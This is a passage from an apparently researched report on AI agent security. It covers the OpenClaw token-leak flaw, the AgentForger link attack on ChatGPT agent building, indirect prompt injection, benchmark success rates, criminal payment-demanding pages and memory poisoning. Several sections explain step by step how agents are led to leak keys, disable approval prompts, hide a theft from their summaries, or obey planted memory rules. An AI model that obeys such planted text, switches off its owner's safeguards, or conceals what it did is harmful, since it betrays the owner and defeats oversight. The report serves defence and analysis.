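The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and confirms that it worked even on gateways that listened only locally. This was possible because the owner's browser started both connections, first to the attacker's server and then to the gateway on the same machine. The gateway could also automatically approve new devices connecting from the same machine, which probably explains why no approval request appeared. According to the advisory, only owners who had logged in to the control page were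 at risk, since otherwise the browser had no token to leak.

### An AI tester finds the same flaw

Another company, Ethiack, had found the flaw a few days earlier with an AI system for security testing called Hackian. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how the company set up an installation and gave Hackian only the installation's address. Hackian recovered the control page's source code from a debugging file supplied with the page, and searched it for the messages that pass between page and gateway. It found that a link could replace the gateway address, tried this, and received the token. The test started at 13:21 UTC on 26 January, and confirmation came an hour and 44 minutes later.

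The speed is impressive, although OpenClaw's code is public and Ethiack sells the tester. It is also not quite clear how much of the attack the AI built alone. Branquinho credits Hackian with the token theft and with noticing that the gateway accepted connections from any site, but writes that "we" combined the two into an attack on local gateways. That version did not switch off any safeguards but, once it had a session, sent the agent an ordinary message asking it to run the attacker's commands.

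Ethiack reported the flaw the same evening, and the maintainers merged a fix a little over two days later, on 28 January. The fix reached users in version 2026.1.29, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected. The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it.

This ends the silent leak, but an owner who confirms without reading will still send the token to a stranger. Neither depthfirst nor the advisory mentions a new origin check. If the maintainers didn't add one, a hostile page could still reach a local gateway, though it would need to get the token some other way. Updating doesn't cancel an already stolen token, so depthfirst advises owners who suspect a leak to replace the token.

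### How many gateways were open to the internet

Unlike the link attack, guessing a weak token or using the proxy bypass requires an exposed gateway, and several firms have tried to count these. Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Further counts come from *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a report by Hunt.io, and from SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*. The figure of 63,000 often attributed to Censys comes from a CyberDesserts blog post, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which relied on CyberDesserts' own search of Censys data rather than on a Censys report.

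| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Control pages, by title | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Control pages, by title, on any port | 17,590 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Response headers, on OpenClaw's usual ports | 8,260 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Control pages, by title | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Control pages, by icon | 40,214 |
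| SecurityScorecard | February, later reading | Separate IP addresses | About 42,900 |
| SecurityScorecard, as CyberDesserts relays it | February | Instances | 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Instances on four ports | 63,070 |

Penligent, a security vendor, traces the 135,000 figure to a news report on SecurityScorecard's findings. The highest figure in SecurityScorecard's own article is about 42,900. The firm also has a live dashboard that refreshes every 15 minutes, so a reporter who looked a few days later would have found a different number. Penligent mentions a claim that the dashboard's count later passed 220,000.

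Much of the disagreement comes from how the instances were counted. SecurityScorecard found two thirds more when it searched for the page's icon instead of its title, though some of the extra instances were new, because the number was rising during its search. Counts also depend on the unit, because one machine can appear more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 28,663 IP addresses for the 40,214 instances.

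The choice of ports (the numbered channels a machine accepts connections on) makes an even bigger difference. Hunt.io found only 47% of control pages on OpenClaw's default port. Most of the rest were on the two standard web ports, often behind a proxy.

CyberDesserts compares 135,000 exposed instances in February with 63,070 on 31 March and concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53%, but the comparison cannot support that conclusion. Its search covered only four ports, and nearly all the results were on the default one. If that port still held 47% of all instances, the full number would have been about 133,000, and exposure would hardly have fallen. The share may have changed in eight weeks, so 133,000 is not an estimate of the true number.

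(A widely shared map of OpenClaw installations was worse than any of these counts. Cruz discovered that it actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.)

SecurityScorecard blames the exposure on OpenClaw's default settings, which it says accept connections from every network unless the owner changes them. Censys and the project's documentation contradict this claim. Cruz describes a setup screen that asks the owner to choose between local access, network access and a private VPN. An owner who chose network access and opened the page over an unencrypted connection got an error message naming the setting that would turn off the blocked check. Many owners then used that setting.

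### Exposed, unpatched and compromised

An exposed gateway is not necessarily a compromised one, and most of those that Censys reached still asked for a token.

Other published figures are weaker evidence of break-ins than they seem. SecurityScorecard links 53,300 exposed instances to "prior breach activity", meaning that the organisation hosting the machine appears in records of earlier data breaches, and a large cloud company will appear in many. The firm gives a similar caveat about addresses it links to state hacking groups. Hunt.io says all the instances it found are vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, but it describes the flaw as an unprotected address that returns stored keys, which does not match the advisory.

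There is better evidence that installations were patched slowly. The title of the control page shows roughly how old an installation is, because the project took its current name, OpenClaw, at about the time of the fix. In Hunt.io's data of 3 February, 8.8% of control pages carried that name. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported on 9 February that the share was 22% in SecurityScorecard's data. So more than a week after the fix came out, 78% of the pages still had an older name, and their installations probably lacked the fix. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations rise even after the project had dropped that name, and could not explain why.

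SecurityScorecard's article reports only 35% of instances as open to remote takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine, citing an earlier measurement, reports 63% as vulnerable. The three shares evidently come from different tests or different groups of machines. None includes the gateways that listened only locally, which scans cannot detect but the link attack could still reach.

Attackers were looking for gateways. Cruz quotes someone whose decoy on the default port received its first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and tried to run commands on the gateway directly, or to make it fall back to a pre-patch version. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, reports that sensors began recording probes for OpenClaw and other AI services on 10 March, though apparently all from one address.

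Evidence of successful break-ins is weaker. The security firm Intruder (2026) reported in a press release that it had seen real-world exploitation, including credential theft. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* claims that criminals hijacked exposed installations and used them to copy prices from travel and shopping sites, and in some cases to break into customers' accounts. DataDome matched the addresses of OpenClaw servers with unwanted traffic to its clients. Some of the servers may well have been hijacked, but the match shows only where the traffic came from, not who directed it. A server's owner can also tell an agent to copy prices, and DataDome itself notes that cheap installations suit adversaries who want disposable machines.

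CVE-2026-25253 is therefore a demonstrated exploit. The probes are observed attempts, and the takeovers are so far vendors' claims.

### Malware that copies the agent's files

An attacker who already has malware on the owner's computer does not need a flaw in the control page. OpenClaw keeps tokens, profiles and memories in plain text, as Tenable points out, so any program running under the owner's account can normally read them.

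Criminals have long used infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and other credentials from a computer and send them to the attacker within minutes. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) names three common ones, RedLine, Lumma and Vidar, and relays a prediction that OpenClaw's folder would become a standard target. At least one such theft has apparently happened since. DataDome cites a Hacker News report headlined "Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files". Neither source reports how common these thefts are.

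The harm a thief can do depends on what the files contain. The gateway token is of little use from outside if the gateway listens only locally. API keys for other services work from anywhere until the owner cancels them. The memory files contain no keys if the owner has been careful, but they describe the owner's habits, contacts and current business, which would help someone write a convincing fraudulent message. Replacing a stolen token takes a minute, but the owner has no similar way to make a year of stolen notes useless.

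### AgentForger: one link creates a new agent

In June 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that, like OpenClaw's, allowed an attack to start with a single link. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents feature lets an employee build agents by describing them in a chat. The agents can use services the employee has connected, such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that an outsider could have an agent built in an employee's name, and called the attack AgentForger.

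The page for building agents accepted a first instruction from the link that opened it. The page submitted this instruction immediately in the employee's session, without letting the employee review it first. The attack worked on anyone who was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. No consent screen appeared because the service was already connected.

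Zenity instructed the builder to attach every connected service, switch all approvals to "Never ask", set up a schedule and publish the agent. The builder did so, then started a preview that ran the new agent on the employee's real accounts.

Reports differ on how often the agent ran afterwards. The Hacker News reports that it ran every hour. Zenity's instruction specified several schedules five minutes apart, and The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that there were twelve. Each schedule was hourly, so together they started the agent every five minutes.

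On every run, the agent searched the victim's Outlook for emails from the attacker with "TASK" at the start of the subject line, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. In Zenity Labs' tests, the agent mapped the organisation's people and projects, and found a merger term sheet and an export of employees' pay. When an email presented the job as a data-protection exercise, the agent searched Slack for passwords and sent one to the attacker. It also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page. That message came from an internal account, so it would not trigger an email filter that looks for suspicious outsiders.

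Zenity classifies the flaw as cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. This usually causes one unwanted action, such as a changed setting. Branquinho uses the same term for the OpenClaw link, and the two attacks start alike. The OpenClaw attacker then stole a credential and used it to run commands on a computer. The AgentForger attacker worked without seeing a credential, because the new agent already had the victim's access and took instructions by email. To stop the attack, the victim would have had to find and delete an agent they didn't know existed, since replacing a password would probably not have worked.

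Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instruction. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made it public on 23 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no sign of abuse, so this too is a demonstrated exploit. OpenClaw's maintainers had been faster, merging a fix about two days after Ethiack's report. But OpenAI runs its service centrally, so its change protected every customer at once, while each OpenClaw owner had to install an update.

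### Safeguards that an intruder can switch off

Both products had a safeguard against this sort of damage, and in both the attacker turned it off with an ordinary command. OpenClaw asked the owner before it ran dangerous commands, but anyone with the token could change that rule. OpenAI states in its security overview that actions that change data need human approval by default, and that an agent's author can configure this requirement. In AgentForger, the attacker's text arrived where the author's instructions would, so the attacker could configure the requirement too.

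The designers meant the approval prompt to protect the owner from an agent that misunderstands a request or follows a hostile email. The owner's credential can change the approval rules, which seems reasonable for that purpose because the owner needs a way to change them. A thief with the owner's token can change them too, because the gateway can't distinguish the thief from the owner, so the prompt offers no protection against the thief. A bank would have the same problem if anyone with a customer's password could also switch off the confirmation code.

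Neither fix changes this, based on descriptions from the developers and the researchers who found the flaws. OpenClaw's fix stops the control page from sending the token to a new address without asking, and OpenAI's fix stops a link from submitting text to the builder. Zenity attributes AgentForger to both the automatic submission and the fact that plain-language instructions could alter approvals. OpenAI's fix deals with the first cause, but somebody who found another way to put text into the builder might still be able to switch the approvals off.

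A more secure design would require something that a thief with the token lacks before allowing such changes. OpenClaw could issue separate tokens for chat and administration, and keep the administration token out of the browser. A thief with a stolen chat token could still ask the agent to read the owner's mail, but couldn't remove the approval prompts for dangerous commands. The gateway could also ask for confirmation on the owner's phone before it loosens a rule. Either measure would annoy owners who manage a rented server remotely and change its settings often. It would also have to stop intruders before they can run commands on the machine itself, because OpenClaw keeps its approval rules there in an ordinary file that anyone with sufficient access can edit.

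Companies can set some limits that an agent's author cannot change. According to OpenAI, administrators decide who may build and publish agents, and workspace settings determine which apps and actions are available to them. If an administrator had not allowed agents to send email, the builder should have been unable to grant that permission, whatever instructions the link contained. The forged agent could then have read the victim's files but not emailed them to the attacker. The same restriction would also have prevented employees from using agents to answer their email.

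## How text on the internet can give an agent orders

In indirect prompt injection, an agent obeys instructions planted in something it reads. Unlike the attacks on Moltbook's database, OpenClaw's control page and ChatGPT's agent builder, this attack doesn't rely on a mistake that a programmer could fix.

### Why a model can take data for orders

The standing instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's post all reach the model in one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, such as the user's turn or the result of a tool. Developers train their models to give the system's and the user's instructions priority over anything in a tool result. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the software enforces it. A sentence in a forum post can always influence what the model writes next, because the agent fetched the post to use its contents.

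Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A visitor could type part of a database command into a form, and the site would paste it into its own command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for untrusted text. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a vendor's introduction to the subject, traces the whole problem to combining trusted instructions with untrusted text.

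Attackers also imitate the markers that separate messages in a model's input. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of successful attacks from a public contest. Fake delimiters and fake user messages were among the tricks that transferred best between models. Text written to look like the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate in the contest itself.

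A developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction outside the owner's message, because the agent often needs to follow such instructions to do its job. An owner who asks the agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps on the program's web page, and Moltbook enrols agents the same way. So the model has to distinguish the instructions its owner would want it to follow from the rest, and an attacker only has to write one that looks like something the owner would want.

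### From a forum post to a stolen file

Suppose an attacker publishes a post that opens with an ordinary complaint about agents losing their settings. Further down, a paragraph addressed to AI agents describes a routine check that involves quoting a configuration file. A heartbeat wakes the owner's agent, the model requests the latest posts, and OpenClaw adds them to the text the model reads.

Normally the model would now write a comment or report that nothing needs attention. If the injection works, it requests the configuration file instead. OpenClaw opens the file because the request is valid and the agent has permission to read it. The file's contents, which may include an API key, are then added to the same sequence as the attacker's instructions for what to do with them. The model next requests a tool to post the key in a forum reply, where the attacker can read it, or to load a web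 address containing the key, which records it in the log of the attacker's server. The model then writes the owner a summary of the day's posts.

That summary may contain no trace of the theft. In most scenarios of a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer did not reveal it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email led an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The log of tool calls would have shown this, but such logs are so long that few owners read them.

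The attack can fail at any step. The model may ignore the paragraph, the file may be elsewhere, or the agent may have no way to send anything out. The attacker also has to guess what tools and files the agent has. This is fairly easy with OpenClaw, because its code is public and its main files have the same names in most installations.

On ordinary web pages, attackers usually hide their instructions from human visitors. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists text shrunk to a single pixel, text in a nearly transparent colour, and instructions in a page's HTML comments or metadata, which browsers don't display. Attackers have less need to hide instructions on a forum for agents.

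### Direct injection, jailbreaks and plain lies

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its instructions and grant a discount. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model break its maker's rules, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. Akamai treats the two terms as equivalent, and they overlap, but the distinction matters for defence. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still forward its owner's mail to a stranger, because forwarding mail is a normal task for an assistant.

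An attacker can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. The security firm Zscaler found a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two models rated the site legitimate when they had no trusted reference to compare it with. Even a perfect method for separating orders from data would not have prevented this error, because the models had believed a false claim rather than followed an order.

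An assistant can also be hijacked without prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes four research findings from July to one shared flaw. One of them concerns Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks but never checks that the click is real. Another browser extension can forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. This seems to be a different flaw, because the model receives a legitimate instruction through the proper channel, and a programmer could add the missing check in an afternoon.

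### How often it works on current models

Most of the comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that ran a contest with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In the first round, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each participant could write one piece of the text an agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

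Those scores are for 2025 models and are now out of date. But Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan also collects attacks that work on several models into a benchmark, which it runs against newer models. Anthropic published results from this benchmark in July, in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, and a newer set in September with Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives Claude's results with extended thinking and without the injection detectors that Anthropic adds to its products.

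| Model | Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 1 / 15 | No | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 1 / 15 | No | 0.4% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 15 | No | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 1 / 15 | No | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | No | 16.5% |
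| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 10 per scenario | Only on an earlier model | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, first attacker | 200 per scenario | Beforehand, on the same scenarios | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Beforehand, on the same scenarios | 90.93% of attempts; all 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Beforehand, on the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
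| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Beforehand, on the same scenarios | 19.47% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark in July and 4.8% in September. The main change was to the benchmark, which had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks from later rounds of the contest. A low score on a fixed set of attacks therefore quickly becomes outdated, and Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security.

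The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios and then runs unchanged on the newest models. A stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 resisted about 97% of the weaker version's attempts but only 9% of the stronger version's, with the same scenarios and number of tries, so a model's score evidently depends a great deal on the attacker's skill.

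Fable 5.1's result is harder to interpret. When a request looks like hacking, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and this happened to about 64% of requests in the test. Every successful attack hit the older model. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself produced no successes at all. That is encouraging, but these were only the requests the classifier let through, so they may have been easier ones. (The same rerouting probably explains why Opus 5 scored 0.56% against the first attacker in July and 2.68% in September. The July test had no rerouting, whereas in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests.)

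Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because real attackers don't know the scenario in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. This is fair for a company's private system, but less so for OpenClaw, which anyone can install at home and practise attacking for as long as they like. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows that this kind of practice works. An automated attacker rehearsed on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

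GPT-Red's results also cast doubt on a claim by Dziemian and colleagues, who call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn because participants could see the whole conversation. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of their contest, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The bound therefore applies only to attackers no better than the people who took part.

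OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the type of attack. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the Terra variant and 2.94% on Luna. Sol's figure is close to Gray Swan's 3.1% for a single attempt. But Luna, the strongest of the three in OpenAI's test, was by far the weakest on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an attack success rate of 43.9% after 15 attempts. Small differences between models in a single test probably mean little.

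The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks run on a mix of older and newer models, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while an automatic check counted 15.4%. These averages are much higher than the best models' rates, partly because the mix includes old models such as GPT-4o-mini. An OpenClaw owner who chooses a cheap or outdated model to save money accepts a risk closer to these averages.

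### What repeated exposure adds up to

An agent that runs all day gives attackers many chances. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time the agent reads a hostile item, and the readings are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the September benchmark, and the agent reads one hostile item at every half-hourly heartbeat, it reads 48 a day. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is then about 4.7% in a day and 76% in 30 days. An agent that visits a forum every four hours, as Moltbook's instructions suggested, would read only six such items a day.

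| Success rate per reading | 6 readings a day for 30 days | 48 readings in one day | 48 readings a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 4.7% | 76% |
| 1% | 84% | 38% | Over 99.9% |

In older tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, while ten attempts succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63%. With independent attempts, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. In a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, although independent attempts would have been nearly certain to succeed by the 25th. A rate of 78.6% matches 11 of 14 scenarios,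 and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test did too, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

Whether an attack succeeds seems to depend far more on the attack itself than on chance differences between runs. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again against Claude and GPT models. Suppose that one hostile post in 500 works half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is still 0.1%. An agent that reads 1,440 different posts then faces the 76% risk from the table, while an agent that reads the same post 1,440 times faces a risk of only about 0.2%, the chance that its post is the one that works.

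Attacks also depend on one another in other ways that make things worse. Attackers can see which attempts worked and reuse them, and an injection that the agent stores in its memory may return in every later session. Thousands of agents use the same few models, so a post that fools one will probably fool many others on the same day.

A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. The agent had instructions never to change certain things because of an email, including OpenClaw's own files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. About 6,000 attempts failed. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.05%. At that upper limit, an agent doing 48 readings a day would still have an even chance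 of a break-in within a month. The rule also assumes that the attempts were a fair sample of what attackers can do, which is hard to believe given the jump between the two versions of Shade.

### Criminal use in 2026

The arithmetic covers only cases where an agent reads a hostile item, and nobody has a good estimate of how often an ordinary agent does. Google searched for injected instructions in a public web archive that crawls two to three billion pages a month. Help Net Security reports that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase alone isn't enough to tell whether they are common or rare. Google also left out social media, where strangers can post most easily.

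Many of the injections found so far are harmless. Some tell an AI to write like a bird or to credit a particular consultant with the page's content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples that the security firm Forcepoint published in April. One was designed to make a coding assistant delete files. Another contained a PayPal link and complete instructions for paying a fixed amount of $5,000. Forcepoint believes this one was meant for immediate use in attacks, and the level of detail supports that.

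A third example contained a request for "the secret API key" and an instruction to the model not to "spit out the flag". Forcepoint classes it as attempted theft, but "flag" is the usual name for the prize in hacking exercises, so this may have been a practice puzzle.

Zscaler's discoveries in July are better evidence of criminal intent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site that claimed to offer a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The criminals filled the page with search terms so that it would appear when a developer, or a developer's agent, searched for help with an error. Human visitors saw a demand for payment for a developer key. Hidden text gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying the 0.0012 ether fee to the criminals' wallet. Zscaler suspects that the criminals chose amounts of a few dollars to stay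 within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. It linked the same person or group to ten code repositories behind similar sites.

Zscaler then gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool in a sandbox and sent them to the page. Four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The criminals' real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed victim.

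In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for injection. Forcepoint had already found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that attackers share them. As of April, neither Google nor Forcepoint had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. This evidence shows that criminals are attempting injection, but the only successes researchers have documented so far are their own demonstrations.

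### Can training solve the problem?

OpenAI makes the most ambitious case for training. It trained GPT-Red to attack a group of other models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As the other models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fake reasoning, which had fooled GPT-5.1 in over 95% of direct attempts, now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports no loss of ordinary ability, so the model has not become safer merely by refusing more work. OpenAI expects to keep making future versions more resistant by training them against stronger attackers.

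Anthropic's results also show that models can improve fast. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time on Opus 5 two months later. With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. That result reflects the model and its filters together, and Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore goes too far in treating it as a possible solution. Even Opus 4.8 let through only 0.08% of attacks with safeguards on, so most of the protection came from the filters.

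Progress has not been steady, either. OpenAI writes that each GPT release since it started this training has been more robust than the one before. But VentureBeat, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connected apps, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's science-test scores and its resistance, too weak to rule out chance, and concluded that the developer's training matters more than general ability.

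Sceptics accept that training lowers the rate of successful injections but doubt that it can reach zero. SuperAlign relays a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that injection may never be fully solved within the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection might never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says injection can't be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Willison has noticed the improvement in his own use but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

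Part of this dispute is about what counts as a solution. For a developer with millions of users, cutting successful attacks by 90% prevents a great deal of harm and may make many small frauds unprofitable. But an owner whose agent can empty a bank account needs to know the worst case, and can't learn that from an average. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and nobody expects training to end that. But an agent's mistake can be repeated more widely than a clerk's, because the same text can fool every agent that runs on the same model.

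The rest of the dispute is about an empirical question, whether attackers will run out of new tricks. So far they haven't. The stronger version of Shade broke all 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5, which had looked almost immune to the earlier version two months before. But Sonnet 5 resisted four fifths of the same attacker's attempts, so a high failure rate isn't inevitable. OpenAI's 0.05% figure comes from the attacker it used to train GPT-5.6. Its case would be much stronger if an attacker the model had never trained against also failed after plenty of time to practise. Gray Swan's new public bug bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, may provide a fairer test, since participants attack complete commercial agents instead of prepared scenarios.

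## How an attack persists in an agent's memory

An injected instruction normally stops working when the session ends. But if the agent saves it to persistent memory, later sessions can load it long after the hostile email or web page it came from is gone. Planting false facts or hostile instructions in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning.

### What the agent saves and who decides

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes two layers of memory in OpenClaw. Short-term memory is the text of the current session, including the conversation and tool results. OpenClaw reuses it until the session resets, which may happen daily or after a period of inactivity. Long-term memory consists of the files described earlier, chiefly MEMORY.md and the daily notes.

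Information can move from the session into the files in three ways. The owner can ask the agent to remember something, or the agent can decide to write it down. In some configurations, OpenClaw also automatically has a language model select what to keep before it shortens a long conversation. A person decides to save something only in the first case, and even then the request may be as vague as "save what matters from today".

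At the start of a session, OpenClaw puts MEMORY.md into the system prompt, together with the standing instructions and the persona. This gives a sentence saved in MEMORY.md more authority than it had when it arrived. A stranger's email reaches the model as a tool result, which has low priority. Once the agent copies a sentence from the email into MEMORY.md, the model receives it next to the owner's rules, often with no sign of where it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering.

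Other assistants keep memories in a database. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, turns the user's request and every stored memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then loads the few memories closest to the request. A separate model, the memory manager, processes the conversation and selects what to store.

A poisoned line in MEMORY.md reaches the model in every new session, whatever the topic, while a poisoned database entry has no effect until somebody makes a related request. MEMORY.md is easier to inspect, though, because an owner can open and read it without the special tools a database may require. OpenClaw's daily notes are also readable files, but the agent has to look up older ones, as it does with database entries. Wang and colleagues add a third target, the collection of reference documents that some agents search for answers. An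 attacker who corrupts one of those documents doesn't need the agent to save anything.

### From a hostile text to a standing rule

Memory poisoning takes four steps. Hostile text enters a session, the agent saves something from that text to memory, a later session loads the saved entry, and the entry changes what the agent does.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, carried out all four on OpenClaw. They used a prompt injection, worded as a memory update, to make the agent add an invented rule to MEMORY.md. Under the rule, the agent had to refuse any request containing the term "C++" and reply with a fixed rejection message. Later, the agent refused a harmless request for a simple C++ program, although the attacker was no longer part of the conversation. Deng and colleagues demonstrated the exploit, but they do not name the model or say how many attempts they made, so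 it is unclear how often the attack would succeed.

A programmer would notice this rule at the first refusal. Entries that look like ordinary preferences are harder to spot. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The agent would then send the attacker a copy of every export while appearing to do what its owner asked.

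Xu and Chen's (2026) research review, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, describes a longer chain, which they call plausible but did not test. It starts with hostile instructions in a workspace file that OpenClaw adds to the model's input. The model follows them and requests a terminal command or a file change, with details the attacker has influenced. The result goes into another workspace file, which a later session loads. If that file is part of a scheduled routine, the heartbeat then repeats the attacker's task without anybody reviewing it. Each step uses a documented feature of OpenClaw, but a model could refuse at several points, and nobody knows how often the whole chain would work.

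### How often planted memories are stored and used

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps separately on six models from the first half of 2026. To test storage, they hid a memory-planting text in 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The planted memory was meant to change the assistant's opinions or conversation in 500 of these documents, and its actions in the other 200. They then tested 400 of the planted memories in new sessions without the original document. They ran the tests of actions in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

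The table gives storage rates for assistants that save memories on their own. The last two columns cover requests related to a memory that was meant to change the assistant's actions.

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, actions | Loaded later | Acted on once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
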